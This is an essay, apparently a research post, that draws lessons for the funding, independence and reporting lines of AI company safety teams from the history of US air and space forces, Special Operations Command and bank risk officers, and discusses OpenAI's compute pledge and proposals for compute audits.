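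The Space Force can't take its budget straight to Congress. Acquisition Talk's *Space Force may have significant autonomy, except in the budget process* explained how the system was expected to work when the service was new. The Air Force and Space Force both submit their plans to one office in the department, headed by a deputy under secretary, which makes trade-offs between them before sending anything higher. That office could in effect veto a space programme by not funding it. The Air Force's head of acquisition would also sit on the Space Force's acquisition council, so the Air Force would know more about the Space Force's plans than the Space Force would know about the Air Force's.

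If Air Force officials have used this position to starve the Space Force, the totals don't show it.

| Fiscal year | Space Force budget | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $15 billion | Projected, transferred from Air Force Space Command |
| 2025 | $28.6 billion | Enacted |
| 2026 | $31.6 billion | Enacted |
| 2027 | $71.1 billion | Requested |

The 2021 figure comes from the Cato Institute, and the 2025 figure is derived from a Department of the Air Force budget summary. The last two are in the department's *Budget request directs record $338.8 billion to Air Force and Space Force* (2026) and its supporting slides. None of the figures is adjusted for inflation.

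Sources disagree on the size of the 2027 budget increase. The department puts it at 124%, but Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome, out years and lots of missiles* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at $40 billion, which makes the increase 77%. The two sources probably count different amounts of the money that Congress passed outside the normal yearly process. The department had asked for $13.8 billion of such money for 2026 but counts only $5.9 billion as enacted, and that gap is nearly as large as the difference between the two 2026 budget figures.

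Congress hasn't passed the 2027 request either. Appropriators in the House of Representatives backed $55.5 billion, according to *Congressional Oversight Reassertion* (SatNews, 2026). That is probably best compared with the $59 billion the department wants through the normal process, since the other $12.1 billion would come from a separate law. Congress has frozen defence spending at existing levels through 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*), so the Space Force can't start its new programmes for 2027 until December at the earliest (Williams, 2026, *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding*).

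The Space Force has had better relations with the Air Force than the history of 1947 would suggest. In *Navigating the Kármán Line*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Spirtas, Harting and colleagues (2024) found relatively little friction between the two services since 2019. Most of the friction they did find involved the many organisations outside the department that also work on space. They expected more trouble as the Space Force grew, particularly over who controls surveillance from orbit.

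The Air Force paid for this research, and the team presented it to the department in August 2022, before the largest budget increases. Spirtas and colleagues also point out that both services had been getting more money and that many of their officers knew each other from their Air Force careers. Those relationships will fade as people retire, so the team recommends formal procedures for settling disputes. Money was already a source of tension by August 2024. Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said in an interview that funding for space "is going to need to double or triple over time" (Albon, 2024, *Securing US space assets is busting the Air Force budget, Kendall says*).

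### Did separation bring in the money?

Judged only by the Space Force's budget, separation looks like an excellent way to raise money. In 2020, the Cato Institute expected the new service to struggle to protect its share and warned that it might become an orphan if Trump lost the next election. He lost, but the budget nearly doubled over four years of requests drawn up under President Biden, so the growth didn't depend on Trump staying in office.

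General Chance Saltzman, then chief of the Space Force, attributed the service's expected funding increase to advocacy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Poised for 80 Percent Funding Boost in 2027 Budget*, he said the service had been able to "make that case" and that the Pentagon, the White House budget office and the president had agreed. A service chief has an obvious reason to believe that his own advocacy worked. But his account fits McCormack's argument about selling the case of air, and it fits equally well with the rival explanation that political leaders already wanted to spend more on space and so welcomed his case.

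The earlier history of the air force helps to separate the two explanations, because its funding and its status changed at different times. In 1926 Congress gave the aviators a better name and more seats on the staff, and ordered a large expansion of the air fleet, but then failed to provide enough money. Airmen blamed the War Department for not pressing for the money, but Hyland thinks the Depression was more to blame. By 1941 the approach of war had led Congress to pay for aircraft freely, although the aviators still belonged to the Army.

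Separation didn't protect funding once the danger had passed, either. The new Air Force started in 1947 with 304,000 people, a fraction of the force that had fought the war. In June 2026 its secretary, Troy Meink, told senators that for 25 years the department's budget had been "the smallest relative to GDP in its history", as quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF senior leaders explain, justify sizable budget boost in Senate hearing* (2026). Meink was asking for more money, so he had good reason to choose an unflattering measure. Even so, decades of independence evidently hadn't guaranteed the Air Force a fixed share of national income.

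The natural comparison for the Space Force's budget is that of the Air Force, the service it left. The Air Force's budget would rise by 25% in 2027, from $214.7 billion to $267.7 billion. If the Space Force's budget had grown at the same rate, its request would have been about $39 billion. The other $32 billion is specific to space, but it is an upper limit on what separation could have contributed that year, because demand for satellites was also rising and an Air Force that still ran them would have wanted more money for them too. The Space Force's request includes $7.1 billion to buy a system for tracking moving aircraft from orbit, a job the Air Force has long done with radar planes. China showed in 2007 that it could destroy a satellite, and Russia and India have since tested similar weapons.

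Some of the earlier growth may also be existing money transferred from elsewhere. Congress ordered the Space Development Agency, which buys satellites, to move into the Space Force by 2022, and the agency's budget presumably moved with it.

Having its own department may protect a service better than being a separate service within a shared department. The Cato Institute reports that the Marine Corps's share of the Navy department's budget has varied between 13% and 23%, while the shares of the three full departments have been fairly stable. However, wars that use a lot of Marines would also change their share, and the Space Force has so far done well without its own department. *How '27 Budget Requests Compare*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Space Force's 2027 request approaches the Marine Corps's.

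War, technology and political backing seem to explain most of the funding in both American cases. They also explain some of the separation, which is Moe's objection again. Separation probably adds someone senior whose only job is to ask for funding. That should help most when the people who control the money are undecided, but there is no good estimate of how much it helps.

### What it cost the neighbours

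In *Space Force*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) argued against a new service before Congress created it, citing what happened to the Army after 1947. Soldiers still needed aircraft to attack enemy troops close to their own lines, and the Air Force had promised to provide them. The Air Force set up a Tactical Air Command to do this but stripped it of resources within two years. Air Force leaders later tried repeatedly to retire the A-10, an aircraft built for this work, and Congress repeatedly stopped them.

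The Army and the Air Force also had to negotiate over who could fly what. An agreement in 1948 gave the Air Force most missions flown from land. Another in 1952 limited the Army's aeroplanes to an empty weight of 5,000 pounds. When the Army bought larger transport planes anyway, to supply troops near the front, the Air Force objected that they duplicated its own. In 1966 the Army gave up most of its aeroplanes, and in return the Air Force dropped most of its claims to helicopters. POGO argues that before 1947 the Army's chief of staff could have settled such disputes with an order.

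Separation makes coordination harder because n separate organisations form n × (n − 1)/2 pairs that may need to reach agreement. Going from two services to three raises the number of pairs from one to three. Hyland makes the same point about land, sea and air. James Forrestal was the first to face this problem. He had fought to keep the services strong as Navy secretary, and then had to coordinate them as the first secretary of defense.

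POGO is less convincing when it blames independence for failures that came before it. The airmen were still part of the Army when American bombers flew over Germany without fighter escorts, and when air and ground forces used incompatible radios. POGO blames the bomber losses partly on the airmen's eagerness to prove that they deserved independence, which is plausible. But the air and ground forces had a common superior, who didn't prevent either problem. An Army chief of staff who intervened might also have given the order Mitchell feared, to split up the aircraft among the ground units.

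The Space Force may repeat the pattern with satellites. Most of its work supports other forces, through communications, navigation and warnings of missile launches. Its more independent mission is space control, which means protecting American satellites and threatening those of other countries. Under the 2027 request, spending on space control would rise by 158%, against 60% for satellite communications and about 70% for missile warning and tracking. That order fits Halperin's theory that organisations favour the work they consider their essence, but a real increase in the danger to satellites could also explain it. Spending on support is still growing quickly, though Spirtas and colleagues note that the other services may worry about getting less help from space.

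The parent service may also rebuild what it lost. Oboho, an Air Force pilot, concluded within months of the split that the Air Force would need a new space component, smaller than the one it had just given up.

The Cato Institute criticised the creation of the Space Force as premature. The Air Force of 1947 had fought a world war, had its own theory of how to win one and had published a large survey of what its bombing had achieved. The Space Force was due to receive only 2,500 active-duty personnel by the start of fiscal year 2021, and it had no agreed strategic theory or distinct culture. The institute feared that such a service would immediately disrupt working relationships and later buy the wrong equipment. Its budget forecast was wrong, but larger budgets don't answer this criticism and could make the equipment problem worse.

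Overhead also takes up a larger share of a small organisation's budget. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a separate space service would cost an extra $840 million to $1.3 billion a year, on top of the cost of setting it up. That is 6 to 9% of a $15 billion budget but less than 2% of a $71 billion one. Hyland is more sympathetic to separation than POGO or Cato, but still writes that the new arrangement of 1947 "created perhaps as many problems as it solved".

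### Why a safety team is in a different position

An AI company could separate its safety function by moving the work to another organisation or relying on an outside evaluator such as METR. The case for this resembles Mitchell's. A head of research who treats safety tests as a support service will probably underfund them and spread the testers thinly across product teams, as the generals did with aircraft.

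The main difference is that an air force, once separated, has its own mission and can bomb a factory without the Army's help, whereas a safety function exists to restrain someone else's mission. It tests models that other people build, and it succeeds when those people change their plans. If it leaves, then even with a larger budget it can see only the models that the company chooses to show it, and the company can go on releasing models without it.

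Hyland's conditions also apply differently to a safety team. The airmen could point to the war they had just helped to win, but safety staff can't easily show that they prevented a disaster, so their best evidence may come only after an accident. The parent organisation's support is also ambiguous. One explanation for why the Army came to support separation in the 1940s is that its leaders feared the air arm would dominate the Army if it stayed. An AI company that is keen to move its safety team outside may likewise be glad to have it further away.

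The losses to neighbouring services are probably the most useful warning. Much safety work is routine and close to the product, such as maintaining filters and watching for misuse. If the safety function becomes a separate organisation with its own ambitions, it may prefer research on catastrophic risks, and product engineers may assume the routine work is no longer their job. The company might then build a second safety team inside the product division, as Oboho advised the Air Force to do with space. Executives would have two sets of test results and could rely on whichever they preferred.

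The arrangement of 1942 fits an AI company better than the one of 1947. Arnold controlled his own training, methods and purchasing and had a seat beside his superior, all without leaving the Army. A head of safety could have the equivalent: the right to hire evaluators, choose the tests, buy computing power and attend the meetings where executives decide on releases. A chief executive could grant all of this in a week, but could also revoke it just as quickly. The airmen wanted a law in 1947 partly because they expected to lose their autonomy when the war powers ran out.

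## Budget: protecting money, staff and computing power

General Arnold controlled his own purchasing from 1942, but the money still came through the War Department. Controlling a budget involves three powers: proposing it (working out what the unit needs and writing the request), defending it to the people who grant the money, and spending it, which includes deciding what to drop when plans change.

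A safety team can lose resources at each stage of budgeting. Suppose the evaluators at an AI company need 1,000 chips for the next quarter. If the head of research writes the request, he may ask for 600. If he also argues for it in the budget meeting, he may give up 200 of those to save a training run of his own. If he controls the chips afterwards, he may borrow another 100 in the weeks before a launch. The evaluators end up with 300, although nobody decided that 300 was the right number.

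Strictly, a budget is protected if the team has the power to spend it, but the team is not very well protected if its rivals set the amount. Two American military organisations gained much of all three powers while remaining within their parent organisations.

### Naval aviation

While Britain handed its naval aircraft to the RAF, the US Navy kept its own, and in July 1921 Congress created a Bureau of Aeronautics to look after them. Bureaus bought most of the Navy's equipment at the time, and each had a chief who made its case to Congress. Several bureaus had shared the work on aircraft, so people who mostly designed ships and their engines were also responsible for planes. The new bureau brought that work together. Its first chief, Rear Admiral William Moffett, could draw up an aviation budget and defend it in person before congressional committees, within limits set by the Navy secretary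 and the president's budget office.

Moffett had commanded a battleship and was not a pilot, which probably helped him with other admirals. He also benefited because Billy Mitchell of the Army wanted to put all military aircraft into one air force, which gave admirals who disliked that idea a reason to show that the Navy took aviation seriously.

The bureau's main weakness was that it did not control officers' careers. The Bureau of Navigation assigned the Navy's officers, and Moffett fought it for years over aviators' postings. In 1926 Congress passed a law that authorised a fleet of 1,000 naval aircraft within five years and reserved command of aircraft carriers for qualified aviators and aviation observers. This gave ambitious captains a reason to go to flight school. Ernest King, who led the Navy in the Second World War, qualified as a pilot at 48 and later commanded a carrier.

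Stephen Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that promotion paths like this one largely decide whether a peacetime innovation survives. In his account, respected senior officers back a new way of fighting and then open a path to high rank for the younger officers who practise it. Without such a path, talented officers leave the new work because they think it will hold back their careers, and twenty years later there are no admirals to support it. Even with one, the change takes about a generation, because lieutenants need that long to become admirals.

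Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) gives more credit to civilians who intervene from outside, and the law of 1926 was a civilian intervention. The American carriers fit both theories, but they also had advantages that had little to do with bureaus or promotions. The Navy expected to fight across the Pacific, far from any airfield, and the naval treaty of 1922 let it convert two unfinished battlecruisers into large carriers. The case shows that a unit can build up money and careers inside its parent, but not how much the bureau contributed to the carriers' success.

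### Special Operations Command

Special forces had a complaint much like Mitchell's. They belonged to the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose leaders tended to put off buying special forces equipment when money was short. In 1980 an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran failed and eight people died, and Congress gradually lost confidence that the services would fix the problem. In late 1986 it ordered the Pentagon to set up Special Operations Command and to give special operations a separate category in the defence budget, called Major Force Program 11. The Pentagon moved slowly, and from 1987 Congress passed further legislation to make sure the commander controlled the money. He gained that control in 1989.

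Rumbaugh, a defence budget specialist at the Aerospace Corporation, explains that the budget line pays only for equipment unique to special operations, while the services pay the command's uniformed personnel and provide the standard equipment. For example, the Air Force might buy an ordinary transport plane, and the command would pay to adapt it for flying low at night. The Army also still promotes the command's soldiers. The commander therefore has all three powers over specialised equipment but much less control over careers, which Rosen thought mattered most.

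The command's share of defence spending has grown under this arrangement. Rumbaugh calculates that organisations outside the military departments received 13.3% of the defence budget in 1994 and 17.1% in 2019, and that the command accounts for a quarter of the increase. That is nearly one percentage point of the whole defence budget, excluding what the services pay. Much of the growth followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, so a separate budget line was not the only cause, but it let the command request the new money itself. In this respect the command may be better placed than the Space Force, which has a more senior title but sends its requests through an office it shares with the Air Force.

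Rumbaugh also describes a drawback. For decades, when a military job went badly, the usual response was to create a new organisation with its own funding rather than hold the services to account. Each new organisation gives the secretary of defense one more to manage.

Protecting a budget from rivals also makes it harder for anyone else to question. The 1986 law created a civilian overseer for the command, an assistant secretary of defense, but that official had a small staff and other duties, while the commander was a four-star officer with his own budget. In 2016 Congress placed the assistant secretary between the commander and the secretary on administrative matters, and in November 2020 the acting secretary had the official report directly to him. By then the command had controlled its own budget for about thirty years. An AI company that gives its safety team a protected budget would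 be wise to decide at the same time who checks how the team uses it.

### OpenAI's 20%

Computing power, senior researchers and time before release are scarce in an AI company, and extra money doesn't quickly buy more of them. A safety team that gets a larger budget in March may find that other teams have already reserved the chips until June.

The best-known attempt to protect computing power for safety was a public promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Most people took that as a promise to the team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute.

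*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever never got close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The company reassessed the team's regular budget every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget meetings. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to him, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

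One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the last. The total used to calculate the percentage also mattered, because OpenAI was growing so fast. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year. The table below assumes that its computing power also triples each year, starting from 100 units in the first year of the pledge.

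| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total | 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 20 | 5 | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 | 5 | 540 |
| All four | 4,000 | 80 | 20 | 800 |

Safety gets forty times as much computing power under the most generous reading as under the least generous one. The words "secured to date" rule out the last column, so safety would get between 0.5% and 2% of all the computing power the company would use over the period, far less than a reader who remembered only "20%" would have expected.

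The pledge also had no interim deadlines. If OpenAI could leave most of the computing power until the fourth year, nobody could show before July 2027 that it had broken its word, and the company closed the team in May 2024.

OpenAI's later statements made the pledge even vaguer. In the summer of 2024, members of the US Senate wrote to ask how OpenAI was meeting the 20% goal or, if it had dropped the goal, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. NDTV reported OpenAI's reply that it would keep its promise over multiple years. Sam Altman then wrote that the company was committed to "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety efforts across the whole company. His wording leaves out "secured to date", which on its face makes the promise bigger, but it also widens the purpose from controlling superhuman AI to anything a company might call safety, which could include filters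 that stop a chatbot from swearing.

The team had only the first of the three powers, the power to propose, which it used repeatedly. Its defender was Sutskever, a cofounder, chief scientist and board member. He voted to remove Altman in November 2023, left the board when Altman returned and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said the team had then lost the only person with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. Five of them said the shortages grew worse after November, while another said the team had been short from the beginning. If that source is right, Sutskever couldn't secure the promised share even while he was on the board.

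If one person had been named to control the promised chips, that person would have had the right to use them and a reason to complain when they didn't arrive. Without such a person, the pledge depended on the goodwill of executives who also had products to launch.

### Anthropic's "sufficient resources"

Anthropic's current rules have close to the opposite gap, because they name a responsible person but no amount. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy leaves open whether the officer can take chips from another team or only report that the safety teams have too few. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct. An employee who thinks safety work is short of resources would still have trouble proving it.

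Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work and grades itself on them. It admits that such work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and hopes that public goals will push the company to fund it. This might work better than promising safety work a percentage of computing power, since outsiders can more easily notice a missed goal than a shortfall in computing power. But Anthropic also sets the goals, can revise them, and states that they are not hard commitments.

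### What companies have disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic made a rare disclosure about its use of computing power. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week, and a large training run that week would have lowered the share. It also leaves out the computing power used to serve customers, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%.

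A small percentage can still be a lot of computing power. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a third of the $10 billion went to research and development (the true fraction may be quite different), 6% of that would be $200 million. Anthropic's safety work would then have used nearly twice as much that quarter as the whole company did in an average quarter of 2023. Whether that is enough depends on how much harder the newer models are to make safe, which neither the percentage nor the dollar figure measures.

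Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. Monitoring would then take about a sixth of the combined total. This compute is for watching AI systems, whereas the old pledge, despite the matching number, was for research. One advantage over an annual budget is that monitoring grows automatically with the work, so nobody has to argue for it each quarter.

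Figures for safety staff and dollar spending are even harder to find. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when OpenAI closed it. Developers have not regularly published comparable numbers since, so outsiders can't tell whether safety staffing has kept pace with the companies' growth.

Computing power should be the easiest of these resources to check. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company to monitor figures like these.

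*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing this across the industry. A company would log every job on its chips, with its owner and data, and sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects from the second group, picked at random with odds proportional to the computing power they use. An outside auditor would then check the result.

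The random sample would catch large deceptions much more reliably than small ones. If a company had mislabelled a fraction q of the computing power in the second group, and reviewers recognised every mislabelled project they saw, their chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 would be 1 − (1 − q)³⁰. That is 96% if the company had mislabelled a tenth of the computing power, but only 45% if it had mislabelled a fiftieth.

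Classifying computing jobs is harder than counting them. Dean and Larsen would count any job that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. A company that counted such work as safety instead could report a much higher safety share without changing how it used its computing power. Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check whether a company had cut capability research from two thirds of its computing power to a fifth, the kind of change they have in mind, but not to check a safety share of only a few per cent.

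### Researchers and time

A chief executive can't move people between teams overnight, as she can with chips. By August 2024, the cofounder John Schulman and seven other researchers had left OpenAI, in addition to Sutskever and Leike (Fortune, 2024). They left for various reasons, and a larger budget might not have kept them.

Rosen's argument is a reason to look at what happens to people who stay in safety work. If a company promotes researchers mainly for making models more capable, a good evaluator will eventually ask to transfer, leaving the safety team with beginners and a few idealists. The closest equivalent to the 1926 law would be a rule that only people who have spent a year or two in safety work can lead a major model launch. It would also produce product leaders who know how to read a test result. But it might attract people who see safety work as just a step towards promotion,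 as some captains who went to flight school in the 1920s presumably saw flying.

Testing time before release is easier to take from evaluators than staff or computing power, because a team that finishes training a model late can still insist on the original launch date. If a company plans six weeks of testing and training runs four weeks late, keeping the launch date leaves the evaluators two weeks. More chips would let them run tests in parallel, but people still have to read the results and follow up on odd ones. A company could protect testing time by counting it from the day the evaluators receive the final model, so that a delay in training would also delay the launch.

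### Waste and ceilings

A fixed share for safety can be wasteful. Twenty-five researchers may have no good use for a fifth of a large company's computing power, and a team that fears losing what it doesn't use will run low-value work to keep its share. Government departments are notorious for rushing to spend their budgets at the end of the financial year for the same reason.

Computing power is easier to manage in this respect than money. Unused chip time can't be saved for later, so a safety team loses nothing by lending out idle chips if it can get them back quickly. Without a firm right to recall them, lending would become another way for the team to lose them.

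There is also some theoretical support for committing early, before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested that give safety a constant share, committing in advance had little downside unless the safety work also made models more capable. That exception is significant because a lot of safety research does make models more capable.

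Gan also asks where the computing power for safety should come from. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers doesn't change when those capabilities arrive. In the model's baseline, giving safety extra computing power early on, taken from customers, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Those numbers depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, so they are better for comparing policies than for prediction. Inside a company, the head of sales will resist taking computing power from customers, and the head of research will resist taking it from capability research.

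The opposite worry is that a minimum turns into a maximum. Once a company has promised 10%, an executive can answer any request for more by saying that safety already has its 10%. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the pseudonymous ptd (2026), proposes a share of compute that rises with the ability of the models. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Companies would commit to 25% by the time models reach 205, and to more after that. The writer bases the 25% partly on the fraction of a nuclear plant's construction cost that goes on safety, which is a loose analogy, and concedes that 25% would not be enough. But the proposal has a measure and a trigger, and an outside organisation calculates the index.

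Congress settled who would request money for Special Operations Command and what kind of thing it could buy, but left the amount open so the command could ask for more as its work grew. An AI company could similarly let its head of safety make a separate request for computing power each quarter, with a guaranteed minimum if executives refuse. The company could also send the board a list of refused requests, with the size of each and the reason for refusal. By Kahn's account, OpenAI's executives refused many such requests.

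## Seniority and reporting lines: whom the head of safety answers to

A head of safety who can't get computing power from one executive can appeal to a more senior one, but that takes some courage if the executive who refused also sets her pay.

Rank, access and reporting lines are easy to confuse because they often go together. A senior head of safety usually has access to the chief executive or the board, but she still answers to the superior who appraises her and decides whether to promote or dismiss her. General Arnold had both rank and access during the Second World War, but he still reported to George Marshall.

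The best statistics on these questions come from banks, where the equivalent of a head of safety is the chief risk officer, who tracks all the bank's risks, from bad loans to trading losses. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers 72 large American banks over about fifteen years. The banks had a chief risk officer or an equivalent in 81% of the yearly observations. The officer was among the bank's five best-paid executives in 21% of the observations and ranked as an executive in only 40%, so about half of these officers lacked executive rank.

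### Four possible superiors

The head of research is the superior closest to the work, so he may hear about a strange test result within hours and can change a training run the same day. But he would be appraising someone whose job is partly to find fault with what his researchers have built, and his bonus may depend on launching it. A head of safety who reports to him might describe a borderline result as "moderate" instead of "high" a few times a year, even if she never suppressed a serious warning, and nobody could say for certain which of those judgements was wrong.

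A head of safety who reports to the chief executive can take her warnings directly to someone who can overrule both research and product, with no manager in between to hold them back. But the chief executive wants to launch the product, and investors will usually notice a late launch sooner than an inadequate safety test. The chief executive may also have little time for her, and a half-hour meeting each month may be less useful than a daily conversation with someone more junior.

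A board committee has no product to launch, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA (2017), has a bank's governing body appoint and remove both the chief executive and the chief risk officer. But directors are part-time and often not specialists. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, the committee responsible for risk met 5.4 times a year on average, so a warning raised at a random time would wait about five weeks for the next meeting unless someone called a special one. In 69% of the observations, no independent director on the committee had worked in finance. Directors of an AI company may likewise need management to explain what a test result means.

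Dual reporting, to the chief executive and a board committee, gives the head of safety regular access to the business, and the chief executive can't easily stop her from talking to the directors. But her superiors may give her conflicting instructions, or each may assume the other has dealt with a warning.

How much the second line protects her depends on who controls her pay. Suppose the head of safety is thinking of recommending a delay. The chief executive would mark her down by 20 points for it at the end of the year, and the committee would mark her up by 10. If the chief executive's opinion makes up a share w of her appraisal, the recommendation changes her score by

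10 × (1 − w) − 20 × w = 10 − 30w

She gains from recommending the delay only if w is below one third. If the chief executive alone sets her pay, w is 1 and she loses 20 points, as she would without a second reporting line. Many safety researchers would recommend the delay anyway, but a company shouldn't have to rely on that.

### Banks with senior risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli studied whether banks with stronger risk management suffered smaller losses. They built an index from six facts about each bank. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.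 The index therefore measures the officer's rank and the committee's quality, but not whom the officer reported to.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen days). The average bank's tail risk was 4.7%.

A bank with a higher score one year tended to have lower tail risk the next. An increase of one standard deviation in the index (a typical amount of variation) was associated with tail risk that was 5.4% lower in comparisons between banks, and 13.2% lower in comparisons of each bank with itself over time. The reduction was useful but modest. These are percentages of the average tail risk, so shareholders would have lost about 4.4% or 4.1% on a typical bad day instead of 4.7%.

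Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006, meaning they had stronger risk management, also fared better in the financial crisis. In 2007 and 2008 they had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and about 11% lower tail risk for each standard deviation increase in the index. How they achieved this is less clear. At first they seemed to have held fewer of the private mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more flexibly for bank size. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite research by Keys and colleagues, who found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of total top executive pay.

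American companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that any risk officer outside the top five earned slightly less than the fifth. Many of those officers probably earned far less. Ellul and Yerramilli argue that overestimating their pay would make the benefit of a senior officer harder to detect, so it shouldn't have created the result.

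A bigger problem is Terry Moe's objection, applied to banks: cautious ones may choose strong risk officers and also avoid dangerous loans.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks chose their risk management to suit the dangers they faced, those with the heaviest losses should have strengthened it most, but they did not. Risk management improved across the industry, but the banks with high tail risk in 1998 still had weaker risk management than the others over the following decade. Apparently, some banks have a lasting preference for risk and keep their risk officers weak.

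Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any constant taste for risk, and the link between the index and tail risk remains. But the comparison doesn't account for changes in that taste. A bank that became nervous in 2003, for example, might have promoted its risk officer and sold its riskiest assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli tried two further statistical corrections and concluded that such changes couldn't explain the whole result, though they admit that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

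### Thirteen banks and their reporting lines

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) looked at reporting lines in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They recorded how 372 American banks were organised in 2006 and then followed their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008.

Aebi and colleagues found that banks with a chief risk officer on the executive board had no better share performance than other banks, after controlling for size, capital, loans and other features. About one in eight of the banks they studied had a chief risk officer on the board.

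The chief risk officer's reporting line could be identified at only 85 banks, most of them large. The officer reported directly to the board of directors at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement. Shares in the 85 banks lost 26% on average.

| Chief risk officer reported to | Banks | Share return | Return on equity, 2007 and 2008 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
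| Board of directors | 7 | 24 points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| Chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower | 16.6 points lower |

These differences are very large. The estimates for share returns grew to as much as 33 points higher and 37 points lower when Aebi and colleagues added more details about the banks' boards, though this also cut the sample to 55 banks.

The two groups were similar in rank. All six officers who reported to the chief executive sat on the executive board, and so did five of the seven who reported to the directors. If the result is real, the reporting line is therefore more likely than seniority to explain it.

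However, there is good reason to doubt the size of the effect, because one unusual bank can noticeably shift the average of a group of only seven. If one of the seven had returned 70 points less, the group's average would have dropped by 10 points.

The poor results of the other six banks are also odd, because most of the 72 comparison banks had no chief risk officer on the executive board. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive bent on growth may neglect what the risk officer says. That would explain why having such an officer didn't help, but not why the six did so much worse than banks without one. Perhaps they were unlucky, or perhaps they had unusually dominant chief executives. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to correct for hidden differences like that.

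They also found that having a risk committee was associated with share returns about 31 points lower, while each meeting it held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before the bank did better than one with no committee. The same doubts about small numbers apply, but a head of safety who reports to a committee that rarely meets probably gains little from it.

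Share prices are an imperfect measure of safety. Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful risk officer may lower a bank's returns in normal years. The problem is worse for an AI company, because an accident could hurt many people who own none of its shares.

### Two superiors by law

The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) describes two of its requirements. Publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee that had an independent chair and met at least once a quarter. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who had experience of assessing a bank's risks and would report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. In 2018, Congress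 raised the threshold for the risk committee to $50 billion.

Some banks appointed a risk officer only because the law made them, which gave researchers a way round the problem of cautious banks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared those that had to make changes with those that already met the requirements. If, for example, the typical daily swing in share prices had fallen from 3% to 2% in both groups, the new officers would have made no visible difference, because the other banks had improved just as much without appointing anyone.

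Risk fell after the law, but neither the committees nor the risk officers had a significant effect on risk. There was weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it.

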